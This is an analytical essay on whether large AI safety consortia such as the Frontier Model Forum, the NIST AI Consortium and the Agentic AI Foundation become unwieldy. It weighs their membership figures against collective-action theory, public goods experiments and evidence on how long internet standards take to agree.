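# Do very large multi-company safety consortia become unwieldy?

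## What is a multi-company safety consortium, and how large do they get?

A multi-company safety consortium is a standing body in which companies, many of them direct competitors, work together on the safety of a technology they make or use. It has a shared task, a board, and rules for admission and voting. Most also have a secretariat of paid staff who don't belong to any member company. Chemical makers, nuclear operators, banks and clothing brands have all run such consortia. In artificial intelligence, the Partnership on AI dates from 2016, and the Agentic AI Foundation, which began in December 2025, passed 300 members in under a year.

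Critics of consortia this large often call them unwieldy, which can mean that members take years to agree, that they agree only on measures that require nothing of anyone, or that members who break the agreement face no consequences. Size may cause these problems, but a group of five can have them too if its members want incompatible things, if each has a veto, or if there is no penalty for breaking the agreement. Judging whether large consortia fail because they are large is mostly a matter of separating the effect of size from these other causes.

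### What counts as a consortium

The Frontier Model Forum is a clear example in AI. Its members are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the news list in the Forum's *Publications*. *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement to a US House subcommittee by the Forum's executive director, lists the same six members. To join, according to the Forum's *Membership*, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, support safety research, and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

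A signed pledge needs much less organization. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies first signed around the Seoul AI summit of May 2024, each signatory promised to write its own framework for severe risks. The pledge has no dues or board, and a signatory could keep its promise without meeting the others. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists what these frameworks usually contain: the key risks, capability thresholds that trigger extra scrutiny or safeguards, tests of whether a model has reached those thresholds, and the safeguards themselves. All six Forum members have published such a framework.

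A technical standards body, by contrast, writes specifications for anyone to adopt, under published procedures for drafts, comments and ballots. The work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, illustrates how a consortium differs. NIST set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. One of the consortium's task groups prepares early versions of standards, which NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* call "zero drafts". These drafts then go into a separate private-sector process, so consortium members can shape a standard at the start but have no power to adopt it.

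Another type is the self-regulatory body, through which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members, with or without government supervision. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which can fine or expel American brokerage firms. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that these three leading developers plan to model their authority on FINRA.

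Some organizations fit more than one of these categories. The Agentic AI Foundation has fee-paying member companies, like a consortium, and governs technical protocols, like a standards body. An organization's function matters more than its label when considering the effects of size.

### Four jobs

Consortia pay for shared research, write standards, exchange warnings, and hold members to their promises. There is no good reason to expect growth to affect all of these in the same way.

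Meserole says the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations. Published findings are a collective good because they benefit every member, including those that didn't help pay for them. As membership grows, more companies could contribute, but more could also free-ride.

A recent example of a standard is a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Two companies may disagree about how bad the same jailbreak is, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a common scale with four scores: how much capability the jailbreak adds, how wide a range of capabilities it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scale becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, but each company that helps draft it is another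 source of objections. The Forum has also invited objections from outsiders until 21 December 2026.

Sharing warnings is more delicate. Forum members tell each other about vulnerabilities, attempts to break into or manipulate their models, and what the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* calls capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. All six members have joined the voluntary agreement that covers this exchange. A seventh could help spot threats, but it could also leak secrets and would add another competitor to the group. The presence of competitors is one reason Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict competition.

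A safety promise made by 50 companies leaves fewer companies uncovered than one made by five, but someone has to check that all 50 keep it. A consortium of 200 companies might be quite good at raising money for research but very bad at keeping secrets, and a general verdict on large consortia would hide that difference.

### How large the AI bodies are

The AI consortia with current counts of their own run from six members to more than 300.

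| Body | Founded | Members | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | 6 (June 2026) | Safety research, shared practices and warnings among frontier developers |
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | 142 | Guidance on responsible AI, from companies and other organisations |
| NIST AI Consortium, formerly the AI Safety Institute Consortium | November 2023 (announced) | about 190 (October 2026) | Methods for measuring and testing AI |
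| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | 305 (October 2026) | Open protocols for AI agents |

Three other bodies are similar. MLCommons, founded in 2020, runs shared benchmarks for the performance and safety of AI systems. The Coalition for Secure AI has worked on security guidance since 2024. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) began in 2021 and maintains a standard for recording where an image or video came from and how it has been edited.

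Partnership on AI's *Our Partners* lists 142 organisations, which join steering committees, help draft recommendations and test them in pilot programmes. This is a looser commitment than the Forum's three years of funding. The Partnership has also had since 2016 to recruit them, as it noted when it admitted five new partners, including MLCommons.

The Agentic AI Foundation has grown so fast that reports disagree about its size. It had 146 members in February 2026 (Salivio, 2026). For May, some reports gave 180 members and others 190. The right figure is 190, which the foundation gave in its own release of 18 May (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) and which fits its August announcement of 57 new members and a total of 247. By 22 October the total was 305. The summary in the foundation's October release gives 60 new members for that quarter, but the breakdown by membership tier adds up to 58, which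 matches the increase from 247 to 305.

When NIST renamed its consortium in May 2026, it still cited "more than 280 organizations", a figure from the consortium's early days. The member list, which NIST updated on 20 October 2026, has 190 entries. Paperwork may explain some of the drop, because existing members had to sign an amended agreement when NIST extended the consortium's scope to AI innovation and adoption.

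### Why a headcount can mislead

Even 190 is too high for some purposes. Duquesne University and the state universities at Albany and Buffalo each appear twice on NIST's list under different names. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, have separate entries. The Frontier Model Forum is listed, as are all six of its member companies. The Partnership on AI, which has 142 partners, is also a single entry.

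Members also differ greatly in how much they can affect the risks from frontier models. NIST's consortium includes OpenAI and Google, but also the New York Public Library, the tractor maker Deere and the information technology office of the State of Kansas. They may all have something useful to say about measuring AI, but a change in the library's practices wouldn't affect those risks.

One way to allow for this is to compute an effective number of members. Give each member a share $s$ of whatever matters (revenue, say, or computing power), so that the shares add up to 1. Then square the shares, add up the squares and divide 1 by the result:

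$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2}$$

The sum in the denominator is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is. If all $n$ members are the same size, each share is $1/n$, the squares add up to $1/n$, and the effective number is $n$. If one company's share is close to 1, the effective number is also close to 1, however many other members there are.

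Suppose three firms in a 100-member consortium each hold 30% of the industry, and the other 97 split the remaining 10% equally. The squared shares of the three large firms add up to 3 × 0.3², or 0.27. Each small firm has a share of about 0.00103, and the squared shares of all 97 add up to about 0.0001. The total is 0.2701, so by this measure the 100 members count as 1 / 0.2701, or about 3.7.

If another 100 small firms join this consortium and the small firms' combined share stays at 10%, the headcount doubles but the effective number remains 3.7. If instead a fourth large firm replaces a small one, so that four firms hold 22.5% each, the headcount stays the same but the effective number rises to about 4.9. A consortium's membership can therefore grow fast while the companies that matter most stay the same. Some of the Agentic AI Foundation's growth may be of this kind. Of the 255 organisations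 it announced as new between February and October 2026, 32 joined as Gold members, 172 as Silver and 51 as Associates.

The formula can mislead because its result depends on which shares are used. If each member in the example has one vote, each holds 1% of the votes and the effective number is the full 100. Under consensus, which means substantial agreement once the group has considered objections, a firm with 0.1% of the market may be able to hold up a text as well as a firm with 30% can. A secret shared with all 100 companies could also leak from any of them. The figure of 3.7 is therefore more useful for judging who could pay for research or change how the industry behaves, and 100 for estimating how long meetings will last.

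Both numbers also leave out companies that are not members. The Forum's six members do not include any Chinese developer or SpaceXAI, which belongs to NIST's consortium.

### What "unwieldy" would look like

A consortium is unwieldy if its decisions take too long, its common rules are too weak, or nobody can hold its members to those rules. These faults can occur separately, and each requires different evidence to establish.

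The evidence for slowness is when a text was proposed, when the body adopted it, and how many other proposals failed along the way. These records prove little about the effect of size unless they are compared with those of a smaller body that had a similar task, or of the same body before it grew. NIST's consortium, which has hundreds of members, shows how easily a delay could be wrongly blamed on size. It began work in January 2024, and in July 2026 NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August. In the meantime, the agency had revised the consortium's purpose, citing a 2025 executive order among its reasons, and had sent the original members new terms to sign. A consortium of ten would have had to wait as well. Size probably did add to the paperwork, since every individual who takes part must be named in a member's agreement, and a newcomer to a project team cannot start until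 NIST has returned the signed amendment.

How weak a rule is depends on its breadth, meaning how many companies it covers, and its depth, meaning how much it makes them change what they do. Measuring depth requires comparing the rule with what members were doing just before they adopted it. If they all already complied, the rule has no depth. Successive drafts are even better evidence, particularly if a requirement disappears around the time a reluctant company signs. The order of events matters because an undemanding rule attracts signatories, so a large consortium with a weak rule may have had the weak rule first and grown because of it.

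The third fault is a lack of accountability, which can be judged by whether anyone checks for breaches and whether the consortium names, suspends or expels members that commit them. A record with no expulsions could mean that every member complied or that nobody inspected them, so some of the evidence has to come from outside sources such as regulators, journalists or accident figures. Blaming size would also require evidence that breaches became more common, or penalties rarer, as members joined. It is not obvious that they would, since a consortium of six may find it harder to expel one of its main funders than a consortium of 300 would to expel a little-known member.

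## Do members contribute less as a group grows?

A consortium runs on its members' money and staff time. The best-known theory of group size, from the American economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), predicts that a large consortium will be short of both. Later work has limited this prediction mostly to goods that cost more to supply as more members share them. The prediction may therefore not apply to much of what a safety consortium produces, which costs about the same however many companies use it.

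### Why a member of a large group holds back

Olson wrote about collective goods, such as published research. Suppose a safety research project costs $1 million and is worth $5 million to an industry, whose companies share the benefit equally. With four companies, each gains $1.25 million, so any of them would rather pay for the whole project than go without it. With ten, each gains $500,000 and none will pay alone. With 100, each gains $50,000. Every company still wants the project, but each can use the results without paying, so each waits for the others to fund it.

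More generally, if a project returns $r$ dollars in total for each dollar spent, and $n$ equal members split the return, a member gets back $r/n$ dollars for each dollar it puts in. A member profits from paying alone only if $r > n$. As the group grows, $n$ eventually exceeds $r$ unless $r$ grows too.

*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) summarises Olson's three sizes of group. In a small or "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide some of it alone. In a moderate group, nobody can provide a significant part alone, but one member's contribution still makes a noticeable difference. In a large group, one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference. These sizes depend on what a member can achieve, so counting the members isn't enough to classify a group. A consortium with three giant firms and 97 tiny ones might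 well be small in Olson's sense.

Olson saw that his definition of a large group came close to assuming his conclusion, so he restated it as an empirical claim that the goods large groups want usually cost more than any one member's small share of the benefit. He didn't think altruism would help much, and compared a person making an imperceptible sacrifice to a man holding back a flood with a pail. He concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest."

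He accepted that large groups can organise if they compel members to pay or offer them something that outsiders can't get. A consortium can do both by charging dues and admitting only paying members to its meetings. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, requires three years' funding from its members. Dues make it hard for a member to avoid contributing money, but it can still send a junior employee to meetings and leave the drafting to others. A company that never joins can free-ride on everything the consortium publishes.

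### When the cost doesn't grow with the group

In the research project above, the total benefit stayed at $5 million however many companies shared it. Oliver and Marwell reply to Olson that many collective goods don't work this way. The key factor is jointness of supply, the degree to which a good costs the same however many people use it. A bridge costs the same whether ten people cross it or a thousand, and lobbying for a tax exemption may cost the same whether it benefits one company or the whole industry.

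They illustrate the opposite case with computer terminals in a university department. Half the staff want to work at any given time, so a department of 10 needs 5 terminals and a department of 100 needs 50. University rules make every terminal available to everyone. A researcher who buys one for $500 raises her own chance of finding a free terminal by 0.1 in the small department and by 0.01 in the large one. The purchase is worthwhile only if she values full access at more than $5,000 ($500 / 0.1) in the small department or $50,000 ($500 / 0.01) in the large one. Olson is right in this case because the cost of full provision rises in proportion to the group.

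With a fully joint good, the number of other users makes no difference to a buyer. Oliver and Marwell had bought a software licence that covered a whole computer, and they let everyone on the machine use it because this cost them nothing. A larger group is then more likely to include someone who will pay. If 1 person in 100 values the good enough to cover its whole cost, the chance that a group of $n$ people includes at least one payer is

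$$P = 1 - 0.99^n$$

That comes to about 10% for a group of 10, 63% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,000.

The formula treats members as random draws from one population, so it overstates the benefit of growth when later members are less willing to pay. Companies with the most money and the most at stake tend to join early. If the first ten members each have a 1% chance of being willing to pay, but the next 90 each have only a 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one of the 100 is willing is $1 - 0.99^{10} \times 0.999^{90}$, or about 17%. That is more than the 10% for the first ten alone, but much less than the 63% the formula gives if all 100 have a 1% chance.

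The formula also assumes that a willing company pays even if it suspects that another would. Suppose instead that all members are identical, that one payment is enough, and that paying costs half of what the good is worth to each of them. If they can't coordinate, each may pay with some probability that leaves it indifferent between paying and waiting. The chance that none of the other $n-1$ members pays must then be one half, which makes the chance that somebody pays

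$$1 - 0.5^{\,n/(n-1)}$$

In a volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member pays. If paying costs half of what each member gains and members decide independently, the predicted chance that someone pays is 75% with two members, 56% with six and just over 50% with 100. About three-quarters of that decline has happened by the sixth member, so a body as small as the Frontier Model Forum would not avoid it by staying small. Talking would help more, since the members could agree who pays.

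### How many contributors a group needs

Usually no single member covers the whole cost, so Oliver and Marwell also ask how many contributors make up the critical mass, the members whose contributions are enough to provide the good for everyone. In their example, the users of a computer system want to buy a $125 program they can all use, and the average user would give $5. If all users are alike, the program takes 25 contributors, whatever the size of the group. If some would give more than others, the group can start with its most generous members.

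| Users | All willing to give $5 | Varied, symmetric around $5 | Varied, with a few very large givers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 25 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 16 | 7 |

The number of contributors needed falls because a larger group contains more people who would give a lot. In the symmetric case, the 100 users include one who would give $8 and six who would give $7. Among 1,000 users, six would give $8 and 61 would give $7, so 17 people could raise the same $125. The fall is steeper when a few users would give very large amounts, but the two varied columns are not strictly comparable. Oliver and Marwell describe both distributions as having a standard deviation of $1, but the probabilities they print for the one with large givers imply a little over $2. Its users therefore differ more overall, which also reduces the number of contributors needed.

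Most real goods are partly joint, with costs that rise more slowly than the number of users. Oliver and Marwell find that larger groups do better at providing these goods if the differences in how much members would give are large enough to offset the extra cost. Almost any variation is enough when costs rise only slightly, but the group needs a few very large contributors when they rise steeply.

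Those contributors also have to find each other. Oliver and Marwell point out that five people who would each give $1 million to a geology museum may never meet if they are scattered at random across a city, but that very rich people tend to know each other. Frontier developers are similarly connected, since they are few and already meet at the Forum. Oliver and Marwell use "group" to mean everyone who benefits from a good. For AI safety research, that group includes far more companies than any consortium does, so a six-member consortium could be the critical mass of a very large group.

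The effect of growth may also depend on a group's current size when its members deal with each other repeatedly. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) modelled a group whose members are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute. Adding members strengthened cooperation in relatively small groups, but in larger ones the temptation to free-ride outweighed this benefit.

### Money and staff time

The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray found in 2001 that Olson's prediction can fail. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and a group's chance of winning depends on its members' combined effort. A larger group is at least as likely to win as a smaller one if the burden of effort on each member rises at least as fast as the square of the effort, even if the winners have to divide the prize among themselves.

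A simplified version shows why. Let a member's cost be proportional to $a^k$, where $a$ is its effort, and let its share of the prize be $1/n$. The member stops when one more unit of effort would cost more than it brings in. If a unit of effort always improves the group's chances by the same amount, $a^{k-1}$ is proportional to $1/n$, and the combined effort of all $n$ members is

$$A = na \propto n^{(k-2)/(k-1)}$$

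When $k = 2$, the total doesn't depend on the size of the group. When $k = 3$, quadrupling the group halves each member's effort but doubles the total. When $k = 1.5$, the same increase cuts each member's effort to a sixteenth and the total to a quarter. The total can therefore rise even when each member contributes less, so evidence that members of large consortia each do less wouldn't by itself show that Olson was right.

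The condition is more plausible for staff time than for money. A company's safety team might easily lend a working group ten hours a month but have to drop a project to lend 100. Spreading the work over more companies avoids asking any one of them for that much time. With money, a rich company can give a second $100,000 about as easily as the first. The result applies only loosely to safety consortia anyway, because they often have no rival group to beat.

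### Experiments with up to 100 people

In a real consortium, the members' interests and the value of the good change as companies join. Experimenters can hold the value fixed and change only the headcount. In the standard game each player receives a sum $z$ and chooses how much of it, $b_i$, to put into a common account. Every player then receives $\alpha$ for each unit that anyone put in, so player $i$ ends the round with

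$$\pi_i = (z - b_i) + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{N} b_j$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, a player loses money on each unit contributed, so a purely self-interested player contributes nothing. But if $N\alpha$ is above 1, everyone does better when all contribute than when nobody does.

*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10. Larger groups did worse when growth reduced $\alpha$, as it does with the shared terminals. When $\alpha$ stayed the same, the study found no statistical evidence that group size alone did harm. Ten is still a small group, so *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) tested groups of up to 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. In most of the experiments, rounds lasted several days, the reward was extra course credit, and the software recorded a contribution of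 zero for anyone who missed a round.

Despite that rule, groups of 40 and 100 provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, a later experimental paper, reports that this advantage appeared when the return $\alpha$ was 0.3 but not when it was 0.75.

A return of 0.3 is still high by Olson's standards, since he had in mind members whose contributions make almost no noticeable difference. *Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) tested his claim more directly. The researchers recruited 2,840 participants and linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play at once for cash. Each player received 120 cents in each of ten rounds. In groups of 60 and 100, the return $\alpha$ was 0.02 or 0.04. At 0.04, a player who contributed all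 120 cents got back less than 5 cents from that contribution, but if all 100 players did the same, each finished the round with 480 cents.

The comparison groups had eight members and an $\alpha$ of 0.25. When the members were spread over the four laboratories, they contributed 26.9% of their money on average, falling from 41.8% in the first round to 12.6% in the last. When all eight sat in the same laboratory, contributions fell from 39.1% to 14.6%. Weimann and colleagues found that groups of 60 and 100 could provide the good in the same way, even though one person's contribution had almost no effect. At a given $\alpha$, groups of 100 contributed more than groups of 60. Cutting $\alpha$ from 0.04 to 0.02 reduced contributions sharply.

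Weimann and colleagues attribute this to how obvious the gain from cooperation is, which they measure as $\alpha - 1/N$. With 60 players and an $\alpha$ of 0.02, the difference is only 0.003, and full cooperation would raise each player's 120 cents to 144. With 100 players and the same $\alpha$, it is 0.01, and full cooperation would raise the 120 cents to 240. Holding $\alpha$ fixed while adding players makes the experiment work like a joint good, because newcomers benefit without reducing anyone else's return. The experiments therefore support Oliver and Marwell's distinction and count against Olson's broader claim.

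Isaac and colleagues got one discouraging result with 40 players. They ran a single group for cash in one sitting, with an $\alpha$ of 0.03, and contributions fell to about 5% by the fifth round and to zero by the tenth. One group isn't much evidence against the eight that Weimann and colleagues ran in each condition. The harder question is how closely students playing for a few euros resemble companies. A student who contributes generously loses perhaps a euro and, unlike a company, doesn't have to justify the loss to shareholders. The steady decline over ten rounds, which also occurs in small groups, may matter more to a consortium that hopes to last for decades.

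### Free-riding in a real consortium

There is little field evidence on how much effort consortium members contribute, partly because effort is hard to measure. *Free-Riding in Multi-Party Alliances* (Fonti, Maoret and Whitbred, 2017) studied a 40-member American consortium for machine tool research. Members joined voluntarily and shared the results. The analysis covered 21 firms, 9 universities and 8 government agencies.

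The researchers asked the person responsible for the consortium at each organisation to rate how well other members could perform and how well they did, both on a seven-point scale. They used the gap between the two ratings as a measure of free-riding. It averaged 1.1 points and ranged from 0 to 4. Comparing members with their own potential avoids counting a small member as a free-rider just because it has little to give, but the gap could also reflect bad luck or poor management.

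Members held back more when they thought the consortium was doing very badly or very well. Extra effort looks wasted in a failing consortium and unnecessary in a thriving one. Members held back less when they thought other organisations of their own type (universities for universities, firms for firms) were collaborating actively. A one-point rise in perceived collaboration went with a modest fall in free-riding, of about 0.12 points. Two more experiments, in which 879 people recruited online decided how much an imaginary partner should invest, produced the same two patterns.

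Fonti and colleagues studied one consortium at one time, so they couldn't test whether 40 members free-ride more than ten would, but their data suggest how size could matter. They asked members to rate only those they had worked with or knew about, and the average member received ratings from about 8.5 others, less than a quarter of the membership. Free-riding is safer when most other members can't detect it. A larger consortium could counter this by publishing what each member contributes, or by dividing the work among groups small enough for members to notice who isn't contributing.

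Rivalry was not a problem in the machine-tool consortium, which worked on basic technology. Frontier developers compete directly, so a company may have a reason to withhold its best safety researchers even if it isn't trying to save effort.

### Which safety products are joint?

A published test suite is close to fully joint because another user adds little to the cost, so Oliver and Marwell's argument favours a large group. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, measures whether an AI model can help with practical problems in virus research. The non-profit SecureBio developed its 322 questions with support from the AI Safety Fund, which companies and philanthropists set up through the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *Annual Report* (2025), safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can all use the test. But a dangerous test can't go to everyone. Another grantee,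 Nemesys Insights, wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, and their release was still awaiting a review of whether the information could itself do harm.

Auditors' hours are like the shared terminals. If each member's models need 500 hours of outside testing a year, ten members need 5,000 hours and 100 need 50,000. Suppose members pay voluntarily into a shared fund that buys these hours and divides them equally. A company that pays for one extra hour gets a tenth of it in the smaller consortium and a hundredth in the larger one. Billing each company for its own audit removes this free-riding problem but leaves the auditor dependent on the company it is judging.

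Research grants combine money, which isn't joint, with findings, which can be. A dollar that goes to one laboratory can't go to another, and the AI Safety Fund's second round funded 11 projects out of more than 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025). The findings are joint if the researchers publish them, as the fund promised at the start of its first round in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024). Adding members therefore doesn't raise the cost of a given finding, but admitting 50 universities that hope for grants means more applicants for the same amount of money.

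### Who paid for the AI Safety Fund

The fund began in October 2023. Its backers were the Frontier Model Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn). The Forum puts the total at $12 million. The first round distributed $4 million among 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, distributed more than $5.2 million among 11, for a total of about $9.2 million. The Forum's larger figure of more than $10 million for research may include money it gave to grantees directly.

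Eight contributors were thus enough to pay for tests that any number of developers can use, as the critical-mass argument implies. Half of them don't train frontier models. Any one of the four companies could probably have afforded the whole $12 million, so this was a small group in Olson's terms. He expected such groups to provide some of a good, but less than would be best for their members, because each contributor ignores what the others gain. The fund's modest size is consistent with that, but it could also mean that the companies prefer to spend their safety budgets in-house.

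The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists the Forum's four founders as supporters, but not its two later members, Amazon and Meta. This is only weak evidence of free-riding. The founders made their commitments before Amazon and Meta joined, and the Forum took over management of the fund after the original administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing. Amazon and Meta may therefore support the fund's work through their dues.

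The Forum's own operating revenue grew in proportion to its membership. Revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025, and membership had grown from four companies to six. This would fit equal dues of about $500,000 per company, although the Forum doesn't break its revenue down by source. If so, Amazon and Meta added to the budget through mandatory dues, while the list of donors to the voluntary fund stayed the same.

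## Do more members make decisions slower?

Members who are willing to pay for a consortium's work still have to agree on what it should do. Whether a large body can agree depends heavily on the voting rule and on how members' interests are related, though simple arithmetic makes agreement look almost impossible. The most detailed evidence on delay comes from the body that writes internet standards. It shows that conflicting interests slow decisions, but it is much less clear that extra members do so by themselves.

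### Counting pairs and vetoes

A group of $n$ members contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. The Frontier Model Forum's six members form 15 pairs, and the 190 on NIST's list form 17,955. If every pair had to discuss a text separately to agree on it, the larger body would have about 32 times as many members but need about 1,200 times as many conversations.

Consortia can avoid most of these conversations. A secretariat that sends each member a draft and collects the comments needs only 190 exchanges per round for 190 members, so its work grows in proportion to the membership. Even proportional growth can take up a lot of time. Giving everyone ten minutes to speak takes an hour with six members and almost 32 hours with 190. ICANN's *Efficient and Effective Policy Development* (2018), a discussion paper from the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, lists some less obvious problems: people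 in larger groups may have more trouble fitting their work together and feel less sure that teammates will help them.

Vetoes could be a bigger problem. Suppose each member accepts a proposal with probability $p$, whatever the others do. The chance that all $n$ accept it is

$$P = p^n$$

If each member independently accepts a proposal with probability $p$ = 0.98, the chance of unanimous approval is 89% with six members and 2% with 190. The larger group would have at least an 89% chance only if each member objected to no more than about one proposal in 1,600. Under majority voting, approval is almost certain in both groups. Nearly all the difficulty comes from needing the last few members to agree, since a rule that tolerates objections from 5% of members would let through more than 99% of proposals in the group of 190. That rule allows nine objectors, and the average proposal attracts about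 four.

Real members don't decide independently. Companies with similar products tend to object to the same things, and a lone objector may give in once everyone else has agreed. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, notes that committees with many participants often reduce to a few coalitions of roughly equal strength. If the 190 members formed five blocs that each voted as one, the chance of unanimity would be 90%. But assuming independence can also make agreement look too easy. When two companies want incompatible designs, whatever wins over one puts off the other, so even two members can stay deadlocked for years.

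### The cost of being outvoted

Majority voting is quick, but it can leave a company bound by a rule it opposed. *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, analyses this trade-off by distinguishing two costs that a decision rule imposes on each member. The external cost is the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against its wishes. It falls as the required share of votes rises, and disappears under unanimity because any member can then block a harmful decision. The decision cost is the time and effort needed to reach agreement. It rises with the required share, most steeply near unanimity, where the last few members can demand large concessions in return for their consent. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost, and there is no general reason why that should be a simple majority.

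A made-up example shows how the choice works. Let $s$ be the required share of votes, let the external cost be $100(1-s)^2$, and let the decision cost be $cs^2$. The total,

$$100(1-s)^2 + cs^2,$$

is lowest when $s = 100/(100+c)$. If $c$ is 25, the best threshold is 80%. If $c$ is 100, it is 50%. Buchanan and Tullock expected larger groups to have higher decision costs for any given share, which here means a larger $c$ and a lower best threshold. A consortium that keeps its founders' voting rule as it grows might therefore become slow because the rule no longer suits its size.

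The best threshold also depends on what the members are deciding. A consortium could sensibly choose a workshop topic by simple majority but require almost everyone's consent before making members share details of unreleased models. Because membership is voluntary, a company that loses a vote can leave. This limits the harm to the company, but the rule may then not cover the companies that most need to follow it.

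Standards bodies mostly use thresholds between a majority and unanimity. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) reports that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, requires consensus but not necessarily unanimity. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) describes two more precise rules. The International Organization for Standardization let two-thirds of its participating members approve a draft, provided that it made every attempt to resolve negative votes. OASIS, a software standards consortium, required two-thirds of its members to approve and allowed no more than a quarter to object. With 190 members, the OASIS rule would require at least 127 approvals and allow at most 47 objections.

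### What slowed down internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that computers use to communicate over the internet. Anyone can join, and participants take part as individuals, though many work for technology companies. Its working groups decide by "rough consensus", which has no formal IETF definition but implies support from well over 51% of active participants. The chair of each group judges whether the group has reached it.

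*Delay and de jure standardization* (Simcoe, 2006) reports that 21 people attended the first IETF meeting in 1986, and that by 2001 meetings regularly drew more than 2,000. Standards also began to take longer. The growth in attendance could explain the delay, but so could the internet's growing commercial value in the same years, which gave companies more reason to fight for their own technology. Simcoe's later work concentrates on this second explanation.

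It begins with a bargaining model in which a committee of $k+1$ members must choose one standard and each member has its own design. In every round, members pay the cost of taking part and may improve their designs. The member with the best design then makes an offer, which can include concessions such as a cheap patent licence. That design becomes the standard if everyone accepts; otherwise, the committee starts another round.

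A better standard benefits everyone, but the winner also gets a private benefit, such as licence income or not having to redesign its products. Another member will accept a design of quality $x$ if

$$\pi(x,0) + \gamma b \geq \beta V$$

The term $\pi(x,0)$ is what the member gains from a rival's design, and $b$ is what the winner loses by making the concession. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that loss that the other member gains. On the right, $V$ is what the member expects to get from further bargaining, and $\beta$ discounts it for the delay.

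Some delay is useful in this model because designs improve over time. Simcoe proves that the committee waits too long only if winning brings a private benefit and concessions lose some of their value when the winner transfers them to the others ($\gamma < 1$). Without a private benefit, members would have nothing to fight over, and if concessions kept their full value, the winner could fully compensate the others.

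Adding members could make decisions faster or slower. Simcoe's 2008 draft of *Standard Setting Committees* formally predicts that the incentive to hold out disappears as a committee grows. A member who waits for another round has a 50% chance of winning in a committee of two, but a 5% chance in a committee of 20. This assumes that each member has a separate design. If 200 members divide into two camps, their incentives are closer to those of a committee of two, so blocs can restore the incentive to hold out even as they reduce the number of separate vetoes.

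To test the effect of conflict, Simcoe followed 2,601 drafts submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. Some became standards, and others became "nonstandards", which provide information or describe experiments without the IETF's endorsement. Both go through the same publication process, but companies have little reason to fight over nonstandards because nobody has to follow them. Standards took 774 days on average, and nonstandards took 595.

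Simcoe measured commercial interest by the percentage of organisations on a working group's mailing list that had .com or .net addresses, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. A simplified version of the test is

$$T = c_0 + c_1 S + c_2 D + c_3 (D \times S)$$

where $T$ is the delay in days, $D$ is the private-sector percentage, and $S$ is 1 for a standard and 0 for a nonstandard. The coefficient $c_2$ picks up anything that delays all documents in more commercial groups, such as difficult technology or a slow chair. The coefficient $c_3$ measures the extra delay for standards, which Simcoe attributes to conflict.

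The main estimate of $c_3$ is 7.8 extra days for each percentage point of private-sector participation. Participation rose by 30 points over the period, which implies 234 extra days, or almost eight months. The 2008 draft gives 5 to 8 days per point and a total of about seven months. The published article, Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), also links the slowdown to conflicts arising from commercialisation.

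The eight-month figure partly reflects a speedup in nonstandards of about 3.3 days per point. When Simcoe looked at standards alone, each point added 4.2 days, or about four months over the whole period. The larger figure is right only if standards would have sped up as much as nonstandards without the conflict. It could also be too low, because authors who met fierce resistance sometimes settled for publishing a nonstandard. Simcoe tried to correct for this by inferring authors' original intent from the number of words such as "must" and "shall" in the first version. That raised the estimate to 12.3 days per point, but with a much wider margin of error.

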